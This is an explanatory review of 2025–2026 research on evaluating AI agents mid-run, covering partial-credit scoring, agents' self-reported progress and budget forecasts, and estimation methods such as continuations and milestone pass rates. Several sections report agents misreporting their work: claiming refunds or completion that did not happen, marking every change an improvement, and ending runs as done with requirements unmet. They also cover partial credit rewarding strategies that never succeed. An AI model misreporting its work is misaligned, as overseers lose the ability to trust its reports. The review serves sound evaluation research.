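Meanwhile, every model's mean partial-credit score on the runs that never succeeded was higher after three hours than after one. So for a typical unsolved run, the score rose while the chance of success fell.

Part of the fall occurs because the easier tasks leave the group as agents solve them. The 77 tasks include 24 that no model solved, and runs on those tasks stay in the count to the end. But part of the fall also occurs within individual runs. If a run has some chance of succeeding in the first hour and doesn't, its chance afterwards must on average be lower than at the start, since success would have raised it to 100%.

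Even so, the work itself may have helped. An agent that sat idle for an hour would also have lost chances, perhaps more.

The half-hourly grading also showed agents damaging their own work. In 65 runs, mostly in games and puzzles, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. AgentBoard's formula would have hidden all of these declines.

Budgets matter much less on other benchmarks. Only 3.8% of runs on Agents' Last Exam reached the five-hour limit. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, they attributed about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. More time probably wouldn't have helped those runs much.

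### Work that the tests don't cover

An agent can also reach every milestone and still not produce what the user needs. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this in its August 2025 *Research Update* with an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year. The agent worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests that the maintainers had written for them. Its changes passed all of those tests 38% of the time (± 19 percentage points).

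METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand, including 4 that had passed the maintainers' tests. They judged that all 15 needed more work before they could be merged into the project. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing change, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had spent on the issues.

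Four changes is a small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four project maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

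That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, yet they rated all the changes in that sample as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. A maintainer can therefore give a change a high progress rating and still reject it, even when it was good enough for the project to merge.

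The two METR studies show that tests cover only part of what maintainers want, but neither suggests that passing the tests made a change harder to merge. In the 2025 study, all 11 reviewed changes that failed the tests had faults in their core function, compared with one of the four that passed, so passing was real progress. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise. Many of the rejected changes might have been accepted after another round.

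### When partial credit pays more than success

The four-tests example isolates a step that raises the score but makes success less likely than another available step would, which the benchmark results don't do. It also shows how partial credit can encourage such steps. Suppose the agent still has 12 steps, but the shared cause is harder to find, and each search succeeds only 30% of the time. The table compares four plans. The score is the share of tests that pass at the end.

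| Plan | Chance of success | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Three searches | 65.7% | 0.657 |
| One patch, then up to two searches | 51% | 0.633 |
| Two patches, then one search | 30% | 0.65 |
| Three patches | 0% | 0.75 |

Three searches all fail with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, so at least one succeeds 65.7% of the time. Runs with a successful search score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average score is 0.657. Three patches always score 0.75 and never succeed. Searching first and patching after a failure does no better than the mixed plans in the table, so making three patches gives the highest average score, even though each patch lowers the agent's chance of success.

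When a search worked half the time, there was no such conflict, because three searches scored 0.875 on average. Patching scores higher on average only if a search succeeds less than about 37% of the time. This is a problem for benchmark designers, because the argument for partial credit is strongest on tasks where agents rarely succeed, and on those same tasks a safe partial result is most likely to outscore an attempt at a full solution.

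Giving the hardest part more weight helps. If the fourth test counts w times as much as each of the others, three patches score 3/(3 + w), while three searches still score 0.657. Searching scores higher once w is above about 1.6. But if each search works only 10% of the time, w has to be above 8. A designer would need to know how hard the last part is for the agent before choosing the weight, and that difficulty changes with every new model.

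If each step counts as a turn, TED's two measures rank the strategies in this example differently. Searching makes more progress per turn, averaging 0.11 because a search that works immediately earns 1 in only four steps. Three patches reach 0.75 in nine steps, or 0.08 per step. But patching has the larger area under the progress curve, at 0.41 of the maximum against 0.30, because the patches start earning credit sooner.

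An agent that doesn't know how it will be scored can't respond to the incentive that partial credit creates, but the incentive still affects whoever uses the scores. Training on partial credit can favor an agent that always fails, as badly designed progress bonuses can. A developer who releases the version with the highest mean score would choose such an agent too.

*T1* (2026), a method for training command-line agents, reports only the average reward on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench because every task there gives partial credit, though it reports the share of tasks solved on two other benchmarks. Its agents had at most 60 turns and one hour, whereas the models in the original study averaged 239 turns under a 90-minute limit. Nothing suggests that *T1*'s agents gave up chances to finish tasks in order to collect partial credit, but the average reward alone doesn't show how many tasks they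 finished.

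## Do agents know how far they have got and whether they can still finish?

Benchmark graders have hidden tests, but most score a run only after it ends. Anyone deciding partway through whether to let a run continue often has little to go on except the agent's own account. That account could be better than a progress score, because the agent has a record of what it has tried and how much of the budget it has used. Five studies from 2026 tested how far to trust such accounts, and the answer depends a lot on what the researchers asked the agent.

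### Naming the current stage

The easiest question is what stage the task has reached. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) asked agents this in τ²-bench, a benchmark where an agent helps a simulated customer and uses software tools to change records or settings. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, acted but not finished, or finished. To find the correct label, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and checked what had changed. This check can't distinguish between the first two labels, so they accepted either one before the agent's first change.

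On the 114 telecom tasks, four of the 11 models hardly ever gave a label. The table shows how often five of the other seven gave the correct label. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the rest from 2026.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
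| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The figures for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Astra are calculated without penalizing a formatting fault. Both models wrapped replies in a data format that the researchers' strict rules don't allow, and under those rules Astra scores zero at every stage.

For the models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong mid-task labels were for a stage that the task had already left. These errors make a run look less advanced than it is, the opposite of the patching agent's problem. In the remaining 10 to 18%, the models declared the task finished too early.

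The newest models also tended to label tasks as being at an earlier stage than they were, but mainly at the end, which may partly reflect how "finished" is defined. In 20 of the tasks, the right ending is to hand the customer over to a person, and Astra never labeled the task finished after doing so (0 of 18 times). In the other tasks, it never used that label before the customer had written something like "it works" (0 of 42 times). Waiting for confirmation is a defensible reading of "finished", so the 48.1% probably understates how well Astra tracks a task.

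The labels can also change while the task stays the same. In a separate scripted test of nine models, the researchers removed a tool that the agent needed for the last step and assigned that step to another system. The share of false "finished" labels rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. An agent might reasonably consider its own part finished, but a program that closes the job when it reads "finished" would leave the last step undone. Such programs are common. Wang and colleagues found that 13 of the 17 agent frameworks they surveyed let a signal from the model decide whether a run continues. In one telecom run, a GPT model measured a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second when the task required 200, then ended the run and marked it as done.

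Asking agents for stage labels can itself lower completion rates. In another test, with eight models, the completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with a harness that relied on stage labels than with one that stopped when the agent made no tool call. Of the runs that relied on labels, 22.7% ended because a label was missing and only 1.6% because the agent declared completion early.

### Announcing success after a failure

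Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied a more serious error, in which an agent tells the customer it has issued a refund but the database contains none. Advani calls this *false success* and looked for it in 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 36% ended with a claim of success, 44% ended with an admission or a handover, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani classified the closing messages by their wording, and a human check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5% of the classifications.

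Models reported between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. Qwen wrote long reasoning before it answered, but this tended to contain arguments that the action must have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

These are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. There were 8,146 successes and 616 false claims of success, so even if every successful run ended with a claim of success, only about 93% of those claims would be correct. Since 82% of all runs succeeded, an agent's claim of success raises the probability that its run succeeded by at most about 11 percentage points.

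False success made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. The simulated telecom customer can check the phone, which Advani suggests may discourage false claims. This explanation is only a guess, since it rests on one such domain and 15 cases. The progress-bar results in the table above come entirely from telecom, so the caution that GPT-6-Astra showed there may not carry over to airline refunds.

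Older models did worse on AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The agents, which ran on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, could record whether they had succeeded. They recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. This excludes 3,120 runs that stopped without recording anything.

One safeguard is to have a model judge the run. Advani tried five models as judges, with five different prompts, and measured how well each combination separated false successes from real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64. Giving that judge the full task specification didn't help (0.63). The judges mostly took a confident closing message as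 evidence that the work was complete.

A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If staff could review one run in ten, it would help them find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. The classifier depends on the vocabulary of its domain, and its score fell to about 0.69 or lower when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

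The judges dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. But none of them could check the database, and even a more capable judge can't tell from the transcript alone whether a refund exists.

### Accepting every change as an improvement

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tried to separate those two limits, the quality of the judge and what the judge can see. Their agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. It made one change per cycle for six cycles, and after each change an evaluator decided whether to keep it. A simulator, isolated from the agent, counted how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up. They tested three evaluators in three runs each, for 54 cycles in all.

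The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 56% of them, sign-ups stayed the same or fell.

The table shows averages over the three runs. The site started with about 33 sign-ups.

| Who decides whether to keep a change | Kept changes that brought no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
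| The simulator's count | 0% by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one of the self-grading runs, the agent first removed two unnecessary steps from the sign-up process, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 47. A clearer headline and button raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. The agent then added a line about existing users, an email field on the front page and a customer's testimonial. These additions are standard marketing advice, but each lowered the count, to 98, 97 and then 91. If the goal had been 100 sign-ups by the sixth cycle, the agent would have reached it in the third and fallen below it in the fourth. The agent recorded all six cycles as improvements.

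The stronger model did somewhat better than self-grading. It was given the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, along with a warning that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. It still kept 40% of the changes that brought no gain, but it also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements, so leniency doesn't fully explain its errors.

A second task was to make a page meet five requirements that anyone could check by reading it, such as an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. This time the same judge kept no useless changes, so it could grade correctly when the evidence was in the files. The agent still graded its own work poorly, with little improvement over the first task. Half of the changes it kept achieved nothing, as it went on polishing a page that already met every requirement.

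Park and Choi call the study a pilot. It used one unnamed frontier model as the agent, and they did not formally freeze their analysis plan before running the study. A bigger worry is that the simulator predicts sign-ups from four features of the site, including page size and text length, using weights the researchers chose. Plausible additions lowered the count because those weights penalized them, and with other weights the testimonial might have helped. Park and Choi therefore make claims about the existence and direction of the gap between the evaluators, but not about how large it would be elsewhere.

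### Predicting whether the budget will be enough

None of these questions is about the budget. An agent could name its stage correctly and make no false claims without knowing that it is about to run out of tokens. Lin and colleagues tested for this directly.

The researchers first recorded each agent doing a task with no budget limit. Then, for every turn except the last, they showed the same model the recording up to that point and how much it had used. The model had to give a range for how much more it would need, or answer "impossible" if it could no longer finish within the budget. The researchers compared each answer with what the recorded run went on to use and whether it succeeded. They asked afterwards because answering during the run would itself have used tokens.

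The five models, current in April 2026, were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and the older Qwen3-235B. Three of the four environments, Sokoban, SWE-bench and Search-R1, had token budgets. In Search-R1, the agent answered questions that could take several searches. In the fourth environment, Warehouse, the agent ran a supply business for about five months in two-week turns and had to stay within limits on money, time and storage. The researchers recorded 128 runs per model in each environment except SWE-bench, where they recorded 64.

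The models that completed the most tasks weren't reliably the best at estimating. On SWE-bench, Opus completed the most, Gemini was best at telling whether a run would succeed, and GPT-5.2 gave the most accurate ranges. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.35 between success and estimation, but they say in one place that this figure is for the ranges and in another that it is for the feasibility verdicts. Across the 15 combinations in their results table that have a success rate, the correlation is about 0.44 for the ranges and 0.45 for the verdicts, which is slightly stronger but still weak.

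The agents' ranges often missed the true figure. Even for Gemini on Warehouse, the best combination of model and environment, the ranges included it only 50.2% of the time. When their ranges missed, all five models guessed too low more often than too high in all four environments, and weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones. In Warehouse, the agents' estimates of storage use were usually better than a calculation that assumed past use would continue at the same rate. For money, that calculation was often as good as the agents' estimates.

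Models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Some of the delay in answering "impossible" is correct. The agent with four failing tests that always searches fails in one run in eight. In that run, it has used two thirds of its steps after the second failed search but still has a 50% chance of finishing, so even a perfect forecaster would have no reason to answer "impossible" until the third search fails. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether the chance of success is 50% or 95%, and a run that failed may still have been able to succeed when the question was asked. The consistently low ranges are better evidence of real optimism.

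Training improved the verdicts more than the ranges. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged feasibility correctly in 25.5% of Sokoban cases before training and in about 90% after training on examples with the right answers. Half of the test cases were feasible, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, and much of the original failure probably came from unusable answers. The model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further training with rewards. Little of this improvement carried over to new tasks, and models trained on one environment kept only 17 to 36% of their score on another.

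### Stopping early

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model answered "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, as a share of answers in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
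| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The rule saved 28 to 64% of the tokens that failed runs would have used and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Models so slow to give up can still save this much partly because the rule needs only one "impossible" answer. If a model answers "feasible" 80% of the time and each answer is independent, the chance of ten such answers in a row is about 11%. Answers within a run aren't independent, so the effect is weaker, but it goes in the same direction.

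The value of stopping runs early depends on how else the tokens could be used. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 60 would succeed. Early stopping halves the cost of the 40 failures but also ends three runs that would have succeeded. The $20 saved pays for 20 more runs, which would bring 12 successes at the same rate. That is worthwhile for someone with a long queue of similar tasks, but not for someone who needs those particular 100 tasks done.

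Savings would probably be smaller in practice, for two reasons. The calculation leaves out the tokens a model would use to answer the question at every turn. It also includes Warehouse, which had some of the largest savings, but where the researchers had set the cash targets and limits so that exactly half of the cases were impossible to complete. The other large savings came from SWE-bench, where the researchers had not built in the failures. On Search-R1, early stopping saved almost nothing.

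### Confidence partway through a search

Two months later, *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seemed to contradict the claim that such warnings are already useful. The study gave agents research questions that can take dozens of web searches and had them report their confidence, from 0 to 100, at every step. It tested five openly available models from late 2025 and 2026, ranging from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, on two sets of questions about hard-to-find facts and one set of expert-level exam questions.

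At the end of a run, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was only 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Combining confidence with four measures based on the probabilities the model gave its own words didn't help. Halfway through, confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded.

Overconfidence alone would be easy to fix by subtracting a fixed amount from every figure. The low AUROC is a worse problem, because runs with lower confidence weren't much more likely to fail. Predicting failure whenever confidence was below 80 at the halfway point would have been right 68% of the time, compared with 62% for predicting failure on every run.

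Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, the English set of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70 to 55 over its first four searches as it tried one clue and then another. The fourth search combined the clues and led it to the right man, and its confidence ended at 95. Stopping the run when confidence was lowest would have ended it just as it was about to succeed.

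The agent's confidence figure at that moment seems to have reflected only the search it was doing, whereas its chance of success also depended on what it might try next. Confidence became more informative after an agent's last change of direction, which fits this explanation, but an observer can't tell during a run which change will be the last.

For these tasks, the researchers recommend letting the agent finish before responding to low confidence. They compared a method that makes the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence drops with one that lets it finish and restarts it if its final confidence is low. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three question sets. But it requires enough budget for another attempt, which an agent near the end of its budget doesn't have.

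The conflict with Lin and colleagues is smaller than it looks. When Li and colleagues also tested three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78. They suggest that an agent can freely abandon a search because it leaves nothing behind, while commands change files and commit the agent to a course. Agents did change direction less often on the command-line tasks. Early stopping shows a similar split, with large savings on SWE-bench and almost none on Search-R1, but this is weaker evidence because most models finished Search-R1 questions in two to four turns, so there was little to save however good the warning was.

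The two studies also set different standards. Early stopping helps if a model occasionally answers "impossible" and is usually right when it does, even if its confidence is useless for ranking the other runs. A model can also partly work out the answer to the budget question from its past use, while its confidence in a research answer depends on facts it hasn't found yet.

When a coding agent with a fixed token budget says its task is impossible, that is probably worth acting on, at least if other tasks are waiting, but a drop in confidence halfway through a web search is not. An agent that expresses no doubt gives little reassurance in either case, because these models kept answering "feasible" through most of the runs they failed. None of the models in these two studies is among the latest. Forecasts may have improved since, as mid-task stage labels did, from 11.5% correct with GPT-5.5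 to 100% with GPT-6-Astra, but nobody has yet repeated the budget test on the newer models.

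## How can an evaluator estimate the chance of success from the middle of a run?

An evaluator can also estimate the chance of success without asking the agent. The most direct way is again to continue the run many times from a saved state and count the successes. When that is too slow or impossible, the evaluator can fit a model to earlier runs, or break the task into milestones and multiply their pass rates.

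### Continuing from a saved state

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how much the first patch lowered the chance of success for the agent that has four failing tests and otherwise always searches. The evaluator saves the state before and after the patch and runs 100 continuations from each, with the same model and settings. Continuations from the earlier state get 12 steps and those from the later state get 9, because that is how many the agent had left at each point. On average, 87.5 continuations from the earlier state succeed, compared with 75 from the later state.

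Any one set of continuations will miss those figures by some amount. A share V estimated from n independent continuations has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/n), and the error of a difference combines both:

√(0.875 × 0.125/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/100) ≈ 0.055

The estimated loss of 12.5 points therefore has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 23 points. After 200 continuations, the evaluator knows that the patch did harm, but not whether the harm was small or large. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. With only four from each state, the standard error is 27 points, more than twice the estimated loss.

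An evaluator can't conclude from a handful of failed continuations that a run is lost. If all eight continuations from a state fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 31%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. *RESCUE* (2026), which uses such continuations to test alarms for robots, guards against the opposite error, in which a few lucky continuations make a hopeless position look recoverable. It replaces the raw success share with a low estimate from the plausible range.

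Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. Their main agent, which ran on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, attempted 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times each, with up to 100 steps per run. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. They picked failed runs from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, where something in the run could have decided the result. For each failed run they picked, they ran eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50). Where the chance of success seemed to fall by 25 percentage points or more, they narrowed down where the drop occurred and ran up to 32 continuations on each side of it.

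Each failed run took an average of 331 continuations, about 55 of which only checked judges' verdicts. The study's 47 failed runs took 15,576 in total, or 13 times as many as the runs in the original experiment.

A progress score based on tests can miss the largest drop in an agent's chance of success. In 35 of the 47 runs, that drop came no later than the agent's first edit, before its work could have made any test pass or fail. In a task from a plotting library, for example, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class, and successful continuations fell from 9 of 32 to 0 of 32, but a score based on tests would not have changed. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, with no single drop making up half the loss.

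The exact location of a drop remains uncertain. When Shen and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated curves whose largest drop they knew, it found the right step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. They could more reliably identify when a run had become very unlikely to succeed, which they defined as the 95% upper bound on its chance of success being below 15%. That point typically came six steps after the largest drop.

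They also ran the test that was only hypothetical in the four-tests example, repeating the continuations for ten of the runs with all 100 steps restored. The largest drop in the estimated chance of success stayed within three steps of its old position in six runs and came later in the other four, so the shrinking budget had caused some of the original losses. For a weaker agent, which used up its remaining steps in 58% of continuations, restoring the budget moved the largest drop later in all ten cases.

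An evaluator who searches many noisy estimates for the biggest difference will tend to overestimate it. Shen and colleagues looked for points where starting over with the remaining steps seemed at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing, and found such a point in 30 runs. They restarted the agent eight times for each. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a forecast of 45%, though chance could explain that gap. Restarting was still clearly better than continuing, which would have succeeded an estimated 26% of the time.

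Continuations take the most computing time early in a run, where they are most useful. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) describes an agent that repairs computer networks. One hour on a graphics processor was enough for 618 continuations from late turns but only 17.8 from the first three. The result was nearly settled by the time one of the agent's actions first brought the network closer to or further from repair, so continuations from late turns added little information.

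### States that an evaluator can't restore

A continuation has to start with all the information the agent had at that point, as well as the saved files. For customer-service tasks, *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the dialogue, the agent's memory, the simulated customer's state, the tools' database and the token counts. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for coding agents, saves the disk and the agent's context together after every turn. It forbids background processes because a copy of the disk wouldn't include a running server.

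Some environments offer no way to save a state. Ye and colleagues handled two of theirs by resetting the task and repeating the recorded actions, which works only if the same actions always have the same effects. Shen and colleagues also repeated recorded commands, and after each step they compared the output and the changed files with the originals. They could reproduce 74% of runs. They dropped the rest, which printed different values each time, so their results apply to tasks that behave predictably.

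If the agent has placed an order or written to a real customer, the evaluator can continue the run only in a simulation. The estimate then depends on how closely the simulated customer behaves like the real one.

### Fitting a model to earlier runs

Continuations are also too slow for someone who needs an estimate before the agent's next step. A fitted model can give an estimate almost immediately. To build one, the evaluator takes many finished runs and records features of each step, such as the remaining budget, passing tests and recent errors. The evaluator then labels each step with the run's final result and fits a model to predict that result from the features. Most football win-probability models work this way.

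The weakness is that every step in a run has the same label. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) measures the effect on estimates with an invented game whose true win probabilities can be calculated. The field is four yards long and the ball starts in the middle. Each play moves the ball one yard toward either end with equal probability. When it reaches an end, the team attacking that end scores a point and the ball returns to the middle. The team that is ahead after 56 plays wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

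They found the exact win probabilities by working backwards. After the last play, the value is 1 for a team that is ahead, 1/2 in a tie and 0 for a team that is behind. One play earlier, it is the average of the values of the two situations that can follow. With the score tied, one play left and one yard to go, a team's chance is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%. Repeating this step back to the first play gives the value for every position, score and time.

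They then fitted a standard machine-learning model to the results of 4,101 simulated games, about 16 NFL seasons' worth. It was only as accurate as a model fitted to 56% as many plays, each from a separate game. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%. Including multiple plays from the same game still helped, since a model fitted to one play per game did much worse.

The model's error estimates were less accurate than its size suggested. The researchers refitted it to 101 resampled versions of the data and took the range that held the middle 90% of its estimates. That range should contain the true win probability 90% of the time, but it did so only 60% of the time when they resampled single plays, 71% when they resampled whole games, and 76% when they resampled games and then plays within them. To reach 90%, the range had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average, more than twice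 the 2.7 points from resampling single plays. They could find the right width only because they knew the true win probabilities, which nobody knows for real football.

The same problem affects agents. A thousand runs of 60 steps give 60,000 rows of data but only a thousand outcomes, and runs of the same task also share its difficulty. The 56% figure comes from a very simple game, and an agent's state is far more complicated, so the loss is probably larger for agents. Unlike football analysts, evaluators can run continuations from a few saved states and check the fitted model against them.

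*EarlyEval* (2026), which predicts results partway through benchmark runs, sensibly keeps all runs of a task together when splitting the data into fitting and checking sets, and weights steps so that a long run counts no more than a short one.

### Stronger agents and easier tasks

Pooling runs by different agents adds a bias that more data won't remove, because promising states come mostly from strong agents. Suppose a strong and a weak agent make 100 runs each. In 80 of its runs, the strong agent completes three of four milestones with half the budget left, and 72 of these runs succeed. The weak agent gets that far in 20 runs, and 6 succeed. A model that doesn't account for which agent is working will put the chance of success from that point at 78%, but for the weak agent it is 30%.

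Telling the model which agent is working solves this for agents with a long record, but a new agent has no record. *EarlyEval* applies the same predictors to new agents, whose strength they can estimate only from the run in progress. The data also get worse once people act on the predictions, because stopping a run early leaves its outcome unknown.

Differences between tasks can make a predictor look much better than it is. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, an evaluator who knew only how often the agent solved each task would have correctly predicted the outcome of about nine runs in ten by always choosing the more common result for that task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore proposes comparing successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. It also describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a system whose training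 includes such pairs and which cut token use by 14.6 to 20.4% with a false-positive rate of 5%.

This may explain an apparent conflict. In Li and colleagues' study, an agent's confidence halfway through a web search barely predicted failure. But *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicted failure after a single round of interaction by applying a simple linear formula to the model's internal activations. The user sets the share of successful runs that must survive the early checks, and at 90% the method saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best rule with only one check. After one round, the agent has hardly done anything, so the activations probably reflect mainly how hard the task is for that model. That is enough for deciding which runs to continue, but not for telling whether step 30 made success more or less likely.

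### Calibrated forecasts that can't tell runs apart

A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the runs it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tried to build such a predictor. They computed 48 numbers from the probabilities that a model gave its own words during a run, such as how sharply confidence changed between steps, and fitted a linear model to predict success from them. They chose a simple model because they had only a few hundred runs to learn from.

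The table compares this with asking the agent how confident it is. The calibration gap is the average difference between predicted and actual success rates. AUROC again measures how well a method separates successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions | Gap, asking the agent | Gap, fitted model | AUROC, asking the agent | AUROC, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 12.1 points | 6.8 points | 0.66 | 0.75 |
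| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.4 points | 10.2 points | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE (expert exam) | 65.6 points | 3.1 points | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the expert exam, the fitted model removed nearly all of the calibration gap but was hardly better at telling successes from failures. Calibration can improve without better ranking because a forecaster who gives every run the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't rank the runs. Such forecasts are useful for predicting how many runs in a batch will succeed, but not for choosing which to stop. Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to completed runs and suggest applying it to unfinished ones, but evidence from other methods gives reason for caution there.

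*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several predictors of success on finished tool-use runs, covering five models and four sets of tasks. The best predictor was often agreement between the original run and three more runs of the same task. No method was reliable everywhere. The probability a model assigned to its own first action had an AUROC from 0.23 to 0.69, where a value below 0.5 means that higher confidence went with failure. Many of the differences are uncertain because the typical 95% interval extended about 0.10 either way.

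### Multiplying milestone pass rates

Neither continuations nor past runs are much help when the agent almost never succeeds. Phuong and colleagues introduced the milestone method in 2024 for tests of dangerous capabilities, where even a rare success matters. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order, starts the agent many times at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the pass rates:

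P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(M_k | M_(k−1))

For a run that has already passed some milestones, the evaluator multiplies only the rates that remain.

If a task has three milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, it completes the task once in 1,000 runs. A hundred full runs will produce no successes about 90% of the time, and the standard error of their success rate is 0.32 percentage points, three times the true rate of 0.1%. Running 100 trials at each milestone instead reduces the standard error to about 0.05 points. This takes a similar amount of compute because each trial covers only part of the task.

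Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks, mainly with GPT-4o. They ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times, starting trials of later milestones from states the model had reached. When a full run had to pass every milestone in order to count as a success, the observed success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven, and the method consistently underestimated the success rate.

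The estimates were low because agents found other routes, which the formula doesn't count. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose steps depended closely on one another, which should have suited the method. The error would probably be larger for a task like debugging a large program, where an agent can fix faults in almost any order.

The product also doesn't account for how many steps the agent has left when it reaches each milestone, which makes the estimate too high. Suppose a task has two milestones. Each attempt at either takes 4 steps and works half the time, and the agent has 12 steps for the whole task. An evaluator who tests each milestone separately with 12 steps finds a pass rate of 87.5% for both, and the product is 76.6%. But in the full task, the agent has only three attempts for both milestones and needs two of them to work, which happens 50% of the time.

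The error comes from the second pass rate. Half of all runs reach the second milestone with 8 steps left, a quarter with 4 and an eighth with none. These groups go on to succeed 75%, 50% and 0% of the time. In total, 87.5% of runs reach the milestone and 50% succeed, so the correct second pass rate is 50/87.5, or 57.1%, instead of 87.5%. An evaluator can avoid the error by saving the remaining budget with the state whenever a run passes a milestone, and starting later trials from those saved pairs. This is close to multilevel splitting, a long-established technique for estimating the probability of rare events.

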